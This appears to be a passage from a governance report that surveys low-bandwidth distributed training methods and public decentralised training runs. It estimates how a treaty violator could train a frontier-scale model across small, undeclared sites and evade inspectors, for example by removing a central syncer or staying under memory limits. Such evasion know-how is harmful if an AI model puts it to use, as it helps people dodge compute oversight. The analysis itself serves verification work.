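DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism with the same compute, in the same time and with 500 times fewer exchanges. The comparison may favour DiLoCo, since the team tuned its outer optimiser but left the settings for ordinary training unchanged. The single replica in the last row, which used the same compute in many small updates, produced a better model than DiLoCo but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo gets less out of each FLOP and each token, because merging eight replicas has much the same effect as using too large a batch.

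The team also varied H from 50 to 2,000. Perplexity at H = 1,000 was only 2.9 percent higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the exchanges, and the team chose 500 as a compromise. Starting DiLoCo from an untrained model raised perplexity by about 0.1. When each replica had a 50 percent chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity was 2.1 percent higher. Training worked with up to 64 replicas, but using more than eight helped little.

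Each machine in these experiments had 16 A100s, an older and slower NVIDIA chip than the H100, so each would have fallen below the MIRI draft's cluster threshold. But the models were tiny, and the main DiLoCo run used only about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula 6ND, a fortieth of the level at which the draft starts to require approval. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues could only extrapolate that larger models would do as well or better.

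### Streaming DiLoCo: exchanging the model in parts

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. At the end of each round, every replica sends the whole model at once, and its chips wait for the result. According to Epoch AI, sites in the INTELLECT-1 run trained for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates, so their chips were idle for about 16 percent of the time.

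*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and having the replicas exchange one fragment at a time. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the replicas would exchange the first after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second after steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is unchanged, but each burst is half as large. A 24-layer model has eight three-layer fragments, so each burst is an eighth as large as it would be if the whole model were exchanged at once.

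Training also continues during the exchange. A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for a fragment and carries on with its inner steps. The merged result comes back a few steps later, when the replica's own version of the fragment has already moved on, so the replica blends the two:

θ_new = αθ_local + (1 − α)θ_merged

Both versions count equally when α is one half. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps increased the error by less than 0.2 percent. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, since a longer one saves little more time.

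Streaming DiLoCo also reduces traffic by sending each number in 4 bits. In the main comparison, two replicas with H = 100 trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The model's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes over the run, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, training would take an estimated 1,097 hours with data parallelism and just under nine with Streaming DiLoCo. A second run with four replicas ended with a slightly worse loss of 2.47, an early sign that quality falls as replicas are added.

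A simulation by the same team suggests that Streaming DiLoCo does not need faster connections for larger models. To keep chips computing 95 percent of the time, it needed 2.0 gigabits per second for a model of 1 billion parameters and 1.1 for one of 100 billion. The larger model has more data to send, but each of its steps takes much longer, which leaves more time for sending. Data parallelism needed 222 and 391 gigabits per second for the same two model sizes.

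The team also simulated DeepSeek-V3, which is a harder case because the model uses only about 35 billion parameters for any one token, so its steps are short for its size, but the replicas have to exchange all 671 billion. Streaming DiLoCo could still keep the chips almost fully busy with 4 gigabits per second, while data parallelism would need 1,000. But the simulation assumes that the sites together complete a step in about 20 seconds, which would finish the run in under two months and requires a great many chips. A business could buy a 4-gigabit connection, but it is 67 times as fast as the household line in Epoch AI's example.

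DiLoCo also needs more memory. Each replica has to store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum, which takes two-thirds more memory than ordinary training. With Streaming DiLoCo, a site can keep this extra data in the cheaper memory of its ordinary processors and load one fragment at a time. The AI chips then need only about 2 percent more memory for a model of 100 billion parameters. Rahman proposes limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, but DiLoCo run this way adds very little to the memory counted under such a limit.

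### Decoupled DiLoCo: merging without waiting for everyone

In both earlier versions, every replica must finish its steps before the group can merge, so one slow site delays the rest and one failure can stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles, describes a system whose replicas do not wait for each other.

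Each replica trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared copy of the model. When a fragment is due to be merged, the syncer waits until a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, have reported. It also allows a grace window for others to report if a short delay would not slow training because the replicas are still busy with their next steps. Then it collects the fragment from the replicas that reported, takes the outer step and sends the result to all replicas. A replica that missed the merge applies the new fragment when it can. One that has been away for long first copies the current model from another replica.

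Since some replicas get through more data than others, the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both counts start from the replica's last update of that fragment. The first factor is the amount of data the replica processed, and the second is its average batch size. A replica that processed half as many tokens in half as many steps therefore gets half the weight.

The Google team also changed the syncer to average the lengths and directions of pseudo-gradients separately, so that the average doesn't shrink as replicas are added. In a test with 16 replicas, using this method for most of the model raised the average score on tasks with images from 28.2 to 33.6.

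The team simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means a failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism spent 27 percent of its chip time on useful work, a version that can continue with fewer chips spent 58 percent, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas spent 88 percent. The team then trained a real model of 5 billion parameters with the same pattern of failures, and it scored about as well as one trained without failures. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 percent only with the 27 percent, although the 58 percent is the fairer comparison.

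A hidden network would have fewer than a million chips, but a site could still drop out because it lost power or inspectors closed it. With this design, the other sites would keep training. The syncer is a more promising target for investigators than any single site, because it connects to every site and merging can't happen without it.

The design also allows different chips to work together. In one test, four replicas ran on one generation of Google's AI chips and four on another, and the slowest were 18 percent slower than the fastest. The team then made the speeds differ more. When the syncer waited for all eight replicas, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer was often merging the work of a single replica. Adding the grace window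 raised the score to 37.0 with no loss of useful chip time.

The most realistic test trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas across four US regions. According to Douillard, the links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. Training was about as fast as with all the replicas in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use data parallelism across regions would arrange better links in advance. The evidence on quality comes from smaller models. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, against 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism.

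These results are good evidence that a few large sites can train together over ordinary long-distance links, but weaker evidence that many small sites can do so over slow ones, because Google designed the system for its own data centres. The system's replicas exchange each fragment every 24 steps, far more often than in the original DiLoCo. At that rate, Epoch AI's figure of 5,300 years would fall only to about 220.

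### Adaptive intervals and exchange between peers

Other researchers questioned in 2026 whether H should be fixed. Stich had already mentioned experiments in which exchanging more often early in training helped. *AutoLoCo* (2026) uses measurements from each completed interval to choose the length of the next. The outer step has to change too, because a pseudo-gradient that covers 500 steps differs from one that covers 100 and may need different momentum settings. AutoLoCo therefore rescales the averaged pseudo-gradient and corrects the Nesterov settings for each interval. This could help a developer who has to choose H for a run that lasts months and cannot afford to repeat it.

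*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the exact average. Replicas mix their parameters with those of their peers, so changes spread gradually through the network and the replicas become similar but never identical. Some of this mixing happens while training continues. The replicas have to wait for the rest, but it brings them closer together. A developer can do more of this second kind to keep training stable, or less to keep the chips busy. A late or lost message makes the replicas a little less alike but does not stop the run. Where replicas exchange directly with their peers, investigators would also have no central syncer to look for.

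In the same paper's tests, training with Streaming DiLoCo's delayed merging broke down when the model was not divided into fragments. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a delay of five steps, this happened after about 900 steps at H = 100 and about 500 steps at H = 30. The fragments therefore seem to keep training stable as well as smoothing the traffic. The paper also points out that the delay saves almost no time on slow connections, because an exchange lasts far longer than five steps.

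### The household example with H = 500

With exchanges only once every 500 updates, Epoch AI's example looks like this:

235,000 ÷ 500 = 470 exchanges

470 × 8.3 days ≈ 10.7 years

Exchanging updates would now take about 11 years instead of 5,300. That is still too long, since Rahman estimates that a violator could usefully train for two years under a treaty. Training during the exchanges would not help, because the line would still need 11 years to carry the data. To get down to two years by exchanging less often, the developer would have to raise H to about 2,700, which is higher than any value in the original experiments.

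At the 100 megabits per second that Rahman assumes, the exchanges would take about six years. On a business line of 10 gigabits per second, they would take 23 days, while exchanging every update on the same line would take 32 years. For sites with good connections, DiLoCo alone could remove most of the communication problem, if H = 500 works as well for a model this size as it did for models more than a thousand times smaller.

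Small sites would then also run short of memory. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes of memory per parameter for ordinary training, or about 8 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3. A site with sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s has 1.3 terabytes. To train a model this large over household lines, several such sites would have to share a single replica and send far fewer bits in each exchange.

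## Compressing updates and splitting a model between sites

If the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, household internet connections would still need about 11 years to carry the updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The sites can shorten this by sending fewer than the 32 bits used for each parameter, and experiments suggest that training works without most of them.

### Rounding the numbers

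Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. The INTELLECT-1 sites exchanged 8-bit numbers, and Streaming DiLoCo uses 4-bit ones. In the household example, 8-bit numbers would cut the transmission time from 10.7 years to 2.7, and 4-bit numbers would cut it to 1.3, which is within Rahman's two-year estimate for a useful run.

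Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) compressed the numbers that sites exchange to 2 bits each in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Their software divides the range of the numbers into four equal bins and replaces each number with the average of its bin. A site sends the bin for each number, plus a short table of the four averages. A model with 512 million parameters ended with a loss of 2.70 whether the sites exchanged 2-bit, 3-bit or 32-bit numbers. With 1-bit numbers, the loss was 4.79.

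### Sending only the largest changes

Sparsification leaves most of the entries out of each update. The usual version, top-k, sends only the k entries that changed most. Choosing entries at random works much worse. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 percent of the entries, the loss was 2.98 with random selection and 2.70 with top-k.

The receiver also has to know where each entry belongs, and positions take up space. To keep them short, the software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picks the largest entries in each block, so 12 bits are enough to identify a position. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, kept 64 entries per block and sent each value in 2 bits:

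4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits per block without compression

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block with compression

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Positions make up six-sevenths of the compressed message. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that encodings close to this limit slowed the software down too much.

This leaves out more than 98 percent of the entries in every round. Many of them are small changes that point the same way each time and would add up to something important. Error feedback preserves them. Each site stores what it did not send and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient:

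a = βe + Δ

e ← a − (the part of a that the site sends)

Here Δ is the new pseudo-gradient, e is the stored remainder, and β is a number slightly below one that makes old remainders fade. The table shows three parameters over two rounds. In this example, the site can send only one entry per round, and β is set to 1 for simplicity.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: new change | 5 | 3 | 1 |
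| Sent | 5 | – | – |
| Stored | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Round 2: new change | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| New change plus stored remainder | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Sent | – | 6 | – |
| Stored | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Without error feedback, the site would send A in both rounds, and the other sites would never receive B's change of 6. With it, B overtakes A in the second round. The site stores every change it has not yet sent, so changes are delayed but not lost.

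### DeMo and SparseLoCo

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), short for Decoupled Momentum, comes from the startup Nous Research and academic collaborators. It keeps an exchange after every batch but makes each one very small. Each site builds up its own momentum from its gradients, sends the most important part and subtracts that part from the momentum. The momentum therefore also serves as error feedback, without using extra memory.

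DeMo uses a technique from image compression to rewrite each block of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, then sends only the strongest patterns. Each pattern changes many parameters slightly, and in the team's tests this trained models better than changing a few parameters a lot.

For a model with 300 million parameters, DeMo sent 7.5 megabytes per step, compared with 637 megabytes for ordinary data parallelism, an 85-fold reduction. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the reduction was 44-fold. Both DeMo models scored at least as well on three standard tests as models trained the ordinary way with recommended settings. But when Peng and colleagues tuned ordinary training thoroughly, it did better than DeMo for the same number of updates.

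If the household network exchanged updates after every batch, an 85-fold reduction would only cut transmission time from 5,300 years to about 62. A developer still has to combine compression with less frequent exchanges, but Sarfi and colleagues found that simply adding top-k to DiLoCo made the model much worse. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent, until these dominate the updates.

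SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback, whose stored remainders accumulate changes from round to round much as momentum does. Two experiments support this explanation. Removing DiLoCo's outer momentum raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. When each site kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of the momentum's entries after each exchange, as error feedback would, the loss stayed at 2.76.

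The table compares the methods on a 512-million-parameter model trained with eight replicas on 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps. Each total is the number of exchanges multiplied by the message size.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
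| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while sending almost 900 times less data. It also came close with a 2-billion-parameter model and 16 replicas, reaching a loss of 2.36 against 2.34 for data parallelism. It matched ordinary training on a small model that, like DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its parameters for each token.

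Each team found that its own method outperformed the alternatives. Peng and colleagues report that DeMo beats DiLoCo when both send comparable amounts of data, which is not the comparison in the table. Several of SparseLoCo's developers also work for Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B. But both teams found that training tolerates very heavy compression.

### The household example with compression

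If the household network could combine 146-fold compression with 500 steps between exchanges, the transmission time would be:

10.7 years ÷ 146 ≈ 27 days

Nobody has tested this combination on a model of that size, but results from small models suggest that it would make the trained model worse. When replicas train for longer on their own, more of their parameters change significantly, so the sites have to send a larger share of the entries. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues with 250 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.77. SparseLoCo did better, at 2.74, when it sent a quarter of the entries, but its loss rose to 3.00 when it sent 1.56 percent, the share behind the 146-fold figure.

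There are two safer ways to estimate the time. A site that sends a quarter of the entries needs one bit per parameter to mark which ones it sent, and two bits for each value sent. That comes to 1.5 bits per parameter, or 21-fold compression, and reduces the time from 10.7 years to six months. Alternatively, the network could keep the 146-fold compression and exchange updates every 30 steps, as Lidin and colleagues did with a model of 72 billion parameters. That would take about 1.2 years. Both estimates are within Rahman's two years.

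These estimates assume that each site receives a single combined update. With top-k, the sites choose different entries, so each site usually has to download the messages of all the others. Peng and colleagues note that every method of this kind has the same limitation. In one of their examples with eight sites, each site sent 128 times less data than in ordinary training but received only 16 times less.

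For the household network with 20 replicas, downloading would take more than eight months at 60 megabits per second, even with the 27-day combination. It would take about a month at 500 megabits per second, the download limit in the tests by Lidin and colleagues. Compression therefore suits a network with a moderate number of replicas better than one with hundreds.

### Splitting a model that no site can hold

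Compressing the messages does not make the model smaller. A site of sixteen H100s has 1.3 terabytes of memory, and training DeepSeek-V3 requires about 8 terabytes, so each replica would have to be split across at least seven such sites.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model between sites by giving each site some of the layers. The first site runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second site, which runs them through its layers and sends its own results on. The activations are several thousand numbers for each token. The last site calculates the error, and the sites pass gradients back along the chain. To avoid leaving most sites idle, the developer divides each batch into small pieces, so the first site can start on a new piece while the others work on earlier ones.

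Even consumer hardware can handle a single layer. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) puts one layer of Llama 3 70B at about 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. But sites that split a model by layer have to send activations across the network for every token, so they cannot save bandwidth by exchanging them less often.

In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this becomes less of a problem as models grow. If a model's layers represent each token with d numbers, most of the computation per token grows with d², while the activations to be sent grow only with d. Doubling d therefore doubles the computation per byte sent. They call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send.

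The measurements support this. On connections of 500 megabits per second, the chips were busy 18 percent of the time with a small model and 82 percent with layers as wide as those of GPT-3. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly what there would be between sites on different continents, the figures fell to 3 and 60 percent.

SWARM, the team's system, has several nodes for each part of the model. Each piece of text takes its own route through the network, with more work going to faster nodes. If a node fails, others that hold the same layers take over, and nodes move to whichever part of the model is short of capacity. In a simulation based on records of machines joining and leaving, moving nodes this way kept the network at 96 percent of its best possible speed, compared with 83 percent when nodes stayed where they were.

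In a four-week test on 400 low-power T4 chips, a model with 1 billion parameters learned about as well per step as one trained with ordinary data parallelism. Its activations were rounded to 8 bits, which seems to have reduced quality only slightly. Network delays had a larger effect on speed. Without them, the T4 chips would have trained an ordinary language model about twice as fast, and the more powerful A100s about three times as fast. Faster chips lose more speed because they finish their work sooner and then sit idle.

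A network of small sites with H100s would suffer more still. DeepSeek-V3 is again a difficult case, because its 35 billion active parameters leave little computation to do between messages. Suppose that seven sites of 16 H100s share the model, that its activations have 8,192 numbers per token, as in Covenant-72B, and that the sites send them in 16 bits. A site in the middle of the chain uploads activations to the next site and gradients to the previous one:

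Chips: 6.3 × 10^15 ÷ (6 × 35 × 10^9 ÷ 7) ≈ 210,000 tokens per second

Line: 60 × 10^6 ÷ (2 × 8,192 × 16) ≈ 230 tokens per second

The chips would be busy about a tenth of 1 percent of the time. A violator could avoid splitting the model by keeping most of it in cheaper CPU memory and loading parts as needed. Ryabinin and colleagues tried this with four layers as wide as GPT-3's, and each batch took 273 minutes, compared with 168 for SWARM. So a site left short of memory by Rahman's proposed limit could still help train a large model, but much more slowly.

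### Shrinking the activations

Activations are harder to compress than gradients because they contain less redundancy and the errors from compressing them accumulate through the layers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), from the startup Pluralis Research, therefore changes the model so that its activations can be represented with fewer numbers.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that started as a plain representation of the token. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all the layers to write their outputs in a small shared subspace. This means that every output is a combination of the same k basic patterns, where k is much smaller than d. A sum of such outputs is also a combination of those patterns, so a site can describe the sum with k numbers instead of d. In symbols, with the patterns as the columns of a matrix U:

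sent = (X − F)U

rebuilt = sent × Uᵀ + F

X stands for the activations and F for the fixed part of the token's starting representation, including its position in the text. Every site has a copy of F and U, so the receiver can rebuild X exactly. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form. The patterns change slowly during training to suit the model better.

No information is lost in transit, but the model's layers are more restricted in what they can write. The team argues that this restriction matters little, because the relevant parts of ordinary models drift towards a small subspace during training anyway. They report cutting traffic by a factor of up to 100 with no loss of quality. In their tests, models with billions of parameters trained as well over connections of 80 megabits per second as over data centre links of 100 gigabits per second. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter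 model across four regions.

The evidence so far comes from Pluralis itself, which published results in July 2026 from Pluralis-8B, a public run that used this method. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run ended within a small margin of a centralised reference run and processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in one place. That is better than SWARM's A100s achieved with ordinary layers, but the model is about one-eightieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

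With 100-fold compression, the household line in the example could carry about 23,000 tokens per second, enough to keep the H100s busy 11 percent of the time. To keep them fully busy, the sites would need around 550 megabits per second, which is ordinary for a business connection but faster than many homes can upload.

A network could also use both kinds of compression. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes applying SparseLoCo separately to each part of a split model. Each site would then exchange pseudo-gradients only for its own layers, and only with sites that hold the same layers in other replicas. If seven sites shared each replica, each site would send about a seventh as much pseudo-gradient data, but would still have to pass activations along the chain for every token.

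### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

All these methods are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Writing the answers takes much of the computing time but needs little communication. A site downloads the current model, works through problems on its own and sends back text, without exchanging gradients or activations with other sites. A model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and takes about 2.4 hours to download at 60 megabits per second. An answer of 10,000 tokens is a few tens of kilobytes and uploads in well under a second.

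Downloads would still cause delays if every site had to wait for the latest version of the model. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by letting sites continue with an older version, often two to five updates behind according to Epoch AI, while the new one arrives. This creates some extra work for the chips that update the model, which must run the sites' answers through the current version before using them for training.

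Writing answers also takes less memory than training, because a site needs to hold only the model's parameters. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on sixteen H100s with room to spare. A site far too small to train the model could therefore write answers for it. The chips that update the model would still need about 8 terabytes of memory, and someone would have to pretrain the model first or start from a public one.

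Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run so far. More than 800 nodes generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The model could learn nothing from a problem if all the answers to it were equally good or bad, so the software discarded those answers. The nodes therefore had to generate more, and they used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. This means about four-fifths of the run's compute went to generating answers, which needs little communication.

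The run does not seem to have produced a better model. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to score below QwQ-32B. They could not tell whether the decentralised setup caused this, because the tests raised doubts about reinforcement learning methods in general. Prime Intellect centralised its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3.

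## What public multi-site training runs have achieved

Since 2024, several startups have trained language models over the internet and published reports on the runs. These reports are the best public evidence on how low-communication training works outside the laboratory, although the developers measured most of the results themselves. The table compares four runs, with FLOP totals calculated as 6ND.

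The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. All the scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who gave every model the test without example questions.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B, first run | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
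| Date | October to November 2024 | 2025 | Finished by March 2026 | Published July 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Nodes | Up to 14 at once, with 8 H100s each | Approved contributors | Up to 20 per round, with 8 or more B200s each | 330 over the whole run, mostly with consumer chips |
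| Places | Up to eight data centres on three continents | Internet | Internet, open to anyone | Internet, open to anyone |
| Connection speed | 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second | – | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Hundreds of megabits per second |
| Time spent computing | 83.0% worldwide, 95.7% within the US | – | 94.5% | – |
| Quality against single-site models | MMLU 32.7 (LLaMA-2-7B: 41.7) | MMLU 24.2 (LLaMA-2-7B: 41.7) | MMLU 67.1 (LLaMA-2-70B: 65.6) | Loss close to that of a single-site reference run |

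### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect had already tried DiLoCo on a smaller scale. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports training models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, and a test in which four workers on different continents each trained for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges.

INTELLECT-1 was about nine times larger and took 42 days. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, or 112 H100s (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Thirty companies and individuals contributed hardware, and the training spanned five countries. The nodes were in at most eight data centres, so at the peak some shared one.

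Each node trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. With all the nodes in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds, and the chips spent 95.7 percent of their time computing. When the network also included Europe, the median exchange took 382 seconds and the share of time spent computing fell to 85.6 percent. With Asia as well, the figures were 469 seconds and 83.0 percent. Some worldwide exchanges took twice as long as the median, which probably explains why the same report gives an average of ten minutes.

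Unreliable connections caused part of the delay. A fast link between two nodes could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason. The nodes passed updates around a ring, so one slow link held up all of them. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the speed between nodes and looked for the ring order that made the slowest link as fast as possible.

The percentages count only the time lost to exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues place step 74,700 about 80 percent of the way through training, which implies some 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds:

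930 × 38 minutes ≈ 25 days of computing

930 × 8 minutes ≈ 5 days of exchanges, if all of them were worldwide

That leaves about 12 of the 42 days for everything else. New nodes joined every few days, and the others usually stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while the newcomer downloaded the model. These pauses can explain only a small part of the 12 days. When four of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model. A developer with its own hardware would probably lose less time than a project that depends on volunteers.

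The quality of the model is harder to judge, because Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with older models instead of training the same one at a single site. On the MMLU test, with five example questions included, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5. That put it between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1) and LLaMA-13B (46.9), which were trained on the same number of tokens, as might be expected of a model with 10 billion parameters. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3, below both LLaMA models (78.2 and 81.1). The LLaMA models were also nearly two years older, and training data had improved in the meantime.

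Epoch AI made a more favourable comparison, estimating that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. But Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, so it may not be a good measure of what a general model could achieve with the same compute.

Prime Intellect also released a version tuned to follow instructions, which scored 49.9 on MMLU. This improvement is poor evidence for distributed training, because the company tuned the model on outputs from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way.

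### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and could run on slower connections. Its nodes trained for 20 minutes in each round, then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates and prepare for the next. Within the United States, INTELLECT-1 spent a slightly smaller share of its time between training periods, but its model was one-seventh the size and it exchanged updates less often. Covenant-72B compressed its updates more heavily, which reduced the data it had to send by more than its larger model and more frequent exchanges increased it.

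The final model came after 6,190 rounds. At about 21 minutes each, these would take three months.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, and at least 70 participants contributed. But Covenant AI capped each round at 20 contributors, and the average was 16.9. About 24 participants were submitting updates at any time, so a replacement was usually ready when a contributor left. Even so, participation was lower than planned for part of the run, and the team had to extend the training schedule. When progress later began to level off, the team reduced the size of the outer step, which helped.

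Training with strangers required checks on their work. A program called a validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they reduced the model's error. It also deducted points when an update helped more with other data than with the data assigned to that participant, since this suggested that the participant had copied someone else's work or skipped the assigned training. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network, and exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service. A company or government using its own sites could trust its nodes and leave out the scoring and rewards.

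Covenant-72B did about as well as older single-site models of similar size. Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2. By the formula 6ND, K2 used 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and LLaMA-2-70B used 8.4 × 10^23, both more than Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, ahead of K2 at 65.5 and LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6, behind K2 at 82.9 and LLaMA-2-70B at 84.3.

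Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality data, about a quarter of which was examples of instructions and answers. Before that phase, it scored 62.5, lower than both other models. The version tuned for conversation beat the other two models on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but scored 63.9 on school-level arithmetic problems, where K2's version scored 79.0.

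Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models used different data and training methods. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and a developer in 2026 should be able to get a better model from the same compute. The scores therefore show that a distributed run can produce a useful model of this size, but not how much better the model would have been if Covenant AI had trained it at one site.

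### Consilience 40B

More compute did not guarantee a better model. The first run of Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but produced a model that scored lower on all seven tests Lidin and colleagues ran. Its MMLU score of 24.2 was no better than guessing. It scored 55.8 on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.8 for INTELLECT-1.

Nous Research used its own method, DeMo, to train a model with 40 billion parameters. Earlier tests of DeMo had covered models with at most 1 billion. The method may have caused the low scores, but so may unsuitable data or the lack of a final phase like Covenant-72B's. The scores come from a competitor, and Lidin and colleagues described the project as still under way in 2026.

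Consilience 40B shows that FLOP can be a poor measure of danger. Under a per-run compute threshold, it would count as a much more serious run than INTELLECT-1, even though INTELLECT-1 was the more capable model.

### Pluralis-8B

Covenant AI's participants needed servers with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Pluralis-8B could use much less powerful hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. Avraham and colleagues report that outside contributors supplied 330 nodes over 40 days and that Pluralis ran a few more itself.

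The model was small enough for a single server, but Pluralis split it into seven stages so that weaker machines could help and no contributor would hold the whole model. Machines without AI chips sent each piece of text through one node in every stage, giving faster nodes more work and avoiding any that had failed. Nodes holding the same stage kept their copies similar by averaging a small part of their parameters in the background.

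The run continued while nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training worked even when some hardware was ten times as capable as the rest. The model got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of nodes took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the team removed the failing nodes.

This is the closest any of the four runs came to a network of hundreds of small sites, but its total computing power was low. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second:

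170,000 × 6 × 8.6 × 10^9 ≈ 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

About 22 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do the same work. The whole network therefore did only about 40 percent more work than one cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that would not have to be declared under the MIRI draft.

Pluralis also kept some central control. A single program admitted new nodes and assigned them to stages, and the company's services monitored the run and saved copies of the model.

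### DiLoCoX-107B and the claim to be the largest

In March 2026, as Covenant-72B was attracting attention, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a decentralised model, DiLoCoX-107B, eight months earlier. The model has 107 billion parameters, 48 percent more than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs, which builds blockchain systems for AI, had worked with China Mobile on the technology behind the model.

The size of a training run also depends on the number of tokens, and 0G Labs gave neither a token count nor any test scores. To match Covenant-72B's compute, DiLoCoX-107B would have needed about 750 billion tokens:

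4.8 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 107 × 10^9) ≈ 7.5 × 10^11

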